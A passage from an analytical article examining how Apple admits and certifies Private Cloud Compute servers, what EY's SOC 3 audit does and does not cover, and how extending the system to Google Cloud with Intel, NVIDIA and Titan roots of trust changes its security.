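2. Apple seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams examine it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
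4. Members of three separate Apple teams hold a signing ceremony, which cannot go ahead without all three teams.
5. A software toolkit runs five checks on each server and prepares a signing request for each one that passes them all.
6. Apple's certificate authority, the system that signs certificates, certifies the server's keys.

The certificate authority is offline, so a hacker cannot reach it through the network. It keeps its keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the keys. The earlier steps guard against other attackers. Someone who added a spying chip during shipping would have to get it past the inspection on arrival, and a corrupt employee could not hold a ceremony alone.

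During the ceremony, the toolkit also collects each server's measurements and compares them with approved values from the transparency log. A server running unlisted software should therefore fail before any phone could reject it. Apple says the whole procedure requires an unbroken chain of custody, authentic and untampered Apple chips, and a configuration that meets its published policies.

The toolkit also checks for the forgery described above by confirming that the hardware security modules have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. If someone at Apple had secretly certified an ordinary server the month before, this check should reveal the extra certificate. But it covers only the modules that the toolkit examines, so if Apple had a second copy of the signing key elsewhere, the check would miss certificates signed with that copy.

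One ceremony may cover thousands of servers, so the people in the room also depend heavily on the toolkit. The ceremony therefore begins with a check that the toolkit is an approved version. An auditor can run a single control on a single server, see the full requests and responses, and repeat the queries by hand.

Apple's overview does not name the outside observer or describe any signature from the observer that a phone could verify. The phone receives a certificate from Apple but no separate evidence that Apple followed the procedure, so users have to trust that it did.

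### One altered server or a dishonest operator

An attacker might still get one altered server through the procedure. Non-targetability limits that server's usefulness, because the attacker cannot steer a chosen person's requests to it. If a person sends 20 requests a day to a fleet of 1,000 equally busy servers, about seven of their 7,300 requests in a year would reach the altered one.

To read half of that person's requests, the attacker would need to alter about 500 servers and get each one past the inspections. Apple combines the two defences because the inspections are meant to make a large attack expensive and easy to discover, while non-targetability makes a small one much less useful.

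Neither defence would stop Apple itself. Apple issues the certificates and runs the load balancer, so it could forge as many nodes as it needed. It could then read everyone's requests and search them for a person's name, without having to steer that person's requests to a forged node.

Apple says outsiders can audit how the load balancer chooses nodes, but Trail of Bits doubts that this would expose an attacker who controlled both a node and the load balancer. It argues that such an attacker should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditors measure network traffic themselves. The main obstacles to a dishonest Apple are therefore the people who would have to take part or stay silent, including three teams of employees, the observer and the auditor.

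### What the auditor examined

Apple commissioned EY to examine its controls over the "Private Cloud Compute Provisioning System", which covers the admission of servers. EY produced a SOC 3 report, a public report on a company's internal controls that follows standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report covers 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and EY signed it on 25 June 2026.

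EY found that the controls were effective throughout the year and gave reasonable assurance that Apple had met its commitments. Those commitments include the three-team quorum, the control on extra certificates, and the rule that each node must pass all five checks before it receives a certificate. EY's opinion is the strongest outside evidence that PCC's original servers are genuine, because EY could test Apple's procedures from the inside, whereas a researcher using the Virtual Research Environment works with a simulated node and never sees the hardware.

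EY's opinion is narrower than a general approval of PCC. EY gave no assurance about the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or about Apple's programme for managing cybersecurity risks. It warned that controls like these may fail because of design flaws in components, failures at a supplier, or persistent attackers with advanced methods. The public report gives EY's conclusion but omits the individual tests and their results, so readers cannot judge how thorough the tests were.

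EY did not examine the companies that house some of the servers, either. Besides its own data centres, Apple uses shared facilities around the world, where it relies on Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC for physical security. Apple expects these companies to film the entrances to server areas, keep the recordings for 90 days and review every quarter who may enter. Apple reads their audit reports once a year. Even before the expansion to Google Cloud, some PCC hardware was therefore in buildings run by other companies, although the servers were Apple's.

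EY intended the report for Apple, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program and business customers in Apple for Enterprise. Anyone else may read it only after agreeing not to rely on it and not to mention EY publicly in connection with it. Most PCC users are in this last group.

Apple issues one of these reports each quarter, covering the previous 12 months, and its list dated 20 July 2026 has four. EY signed the earliest, for the year to 31 July 2025, on 4 February 2026, more than 15 months after Apple opened PCC to researchers. EY gave the same favourable opinion in it, with the same exclusions. The latest report came eight weeks after the end of the year it covers. That year ended 39 days before Apple announced PCC on Google Cloud, so the report gives no assurance about the machines there.

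### More vendors on Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, Apple no longer makes the hardware that has to prove its identity. Three other companies supply the main protections:

- Intel's processors use Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to run confidential virtual machines. Intel says TDX encrypts the virtual machine's memory and supports remote attestation. Google's administrators should therefore be unable to read a request from the server's main operating system.
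- NVIDIA Confidential Computing protects data in the graphics processors that run the model. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, explain for Google that the two technologies together cover the whole path from the main processor to the graphics processor.
- Google's Titan chip guards the server's startup. As Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes, it sits between the memory that holds the startup code and the components that run it.

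This arrangement makes the forgery described earlier harder. Intel signs the certificates that identify its platforms, and Apple cannot produce Intel's signature. If phones require that signature, Apple would need either Intel's help or a key extracted from a real Intel processor to pass off an ordinary server as a protected one.

For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires attestations that rest on at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors. Google both runs the servers and makes Titan, so if everything depended on Titan, PCC on Google Cloud would have the weakness that *OpenPcc* criticised in Apple's original design, with Google in Apple's place. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) concludes that an attacker who compromised one vendor could not break the chain of verification. That is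 a fair reading for the components the rule covers, but Apple's announcement does not list them or specify which vendors' roots of trust each one uses.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all Google Cloud hardware in PCC. Attestation alone would not catch an attacker who bought an Intel server, extracted its attestation key in a laboratory and used the key to sign false statements. Intel's certificate for that key would be real, but the server would not be in Apple's ledger. The ledger stops this attack if something checks it before the phone sends a request, but Apple has not explained whether the phone does this check or whether outsiders can read the ledger.

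Adding vendors lowers some risks and raises others. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor independently had a 2% chance of a serious security failure in a given year. An attacker who needed two particular vendors to fail would succeed in 0.04% of years. But some flaws let data out through a single component, and with three vendors, at least one would fail in about 5.9% of years, compared with 2% for a single vendor.

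Apple does not treat confidential computing as sufficient protection. Someone with privileged access to the server may be able to work out secrets from outside the virtual machine through side channels, such as the time an operation takes. TDX is meant to spare customers from having to trust the host, the software that runs the virtual machines, but Apple still requires the host and all the firmware to meet its transparency rules. InfoQ's description of the system as "cryptographic proof" that no operator can ever see the data is too strong, because attestation can prove which software and hardware a server has but not that the hardware is free of side channels.

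Apple's decision gives researchers more code to examine, and some of it is more open than Apple's own. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla report that Apple and Google built an open-source host for PCC so that outsiders could inspect it. The software on Apple's own servers lacks reproducible builds, but *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that Intel's TDX modules have them and are open source.

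Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. If the protections work, Google has no readable requests to hand over. A government could still order Google to alter the machines, and the second root of trust and the ledger are the defences against that. They are weaker against the US government, which could put pressure on several of the companies at once because Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American.

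Sandhu also argued that Apple moved to Google Cloud because Google built the models behind the new features, and that the privacy design was a way to manage this dependence. Apple's motive does not affect whether the protections work, but it suggests that Apple would find it hard to leave Google if they proved inadequate.

Apple writes the phone software that decides which certificates to accept, so it could weaken the two-vendor rule with an update. Unlike a secretly certified server, that change would be on users' own devices, where researchers could find it.

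### Apple's promises for 2026

In its June 2026 announcement, Apple left several of its promises about Google Cloud to be fulfilled later in the year. NVIDIA confirmed that month that PCC was already using NVIDIA graphics processors.

The first technical details came at the Confidential Computing Summit later in June. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a four-level security scale for cloud AI. Level 2 includes public logs and non-targetability, but only Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampering in the supply chain. On Apple's scale, a system can therefore have fully inspectable software and still lack strong evidence that its hardware is genuine.

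The Security Guide has grown since the announcement, but the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded has no entry with Google Cloud, Intel, NVIDIA or Titan in its title. Entries with general titles, such as "Hardware Integrity", might cover some of the new machines. ConductAtlas was still checking the guide on 21 October 2026 and had recorded no version later than 14 August.

| Apple's promise for PCC on Google Cloud | Latest public evidence |
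|---|---|
| Technical details at the June summit | Krstić gave the talk |
| Full protections, phased in over the summer | InfoQ still described a preview in July; no confirmation that Apple has finished |
| Updated Security Guide | Larger guide by August, with no section named after Google Cloud by 21 October |
| Published binaries and research tools | Converge Digest described researchers' access as still to come in late June; no confirmed release |
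| Live nodes in research mode | Also still to come in late June; no confirmed access |

The last two matter most for checking the hardware. With a live node, a researcher could request an attestation from a real Google Cloud server, see which vendors had signed it and test whether the two-vendor rule works as Apple describes.
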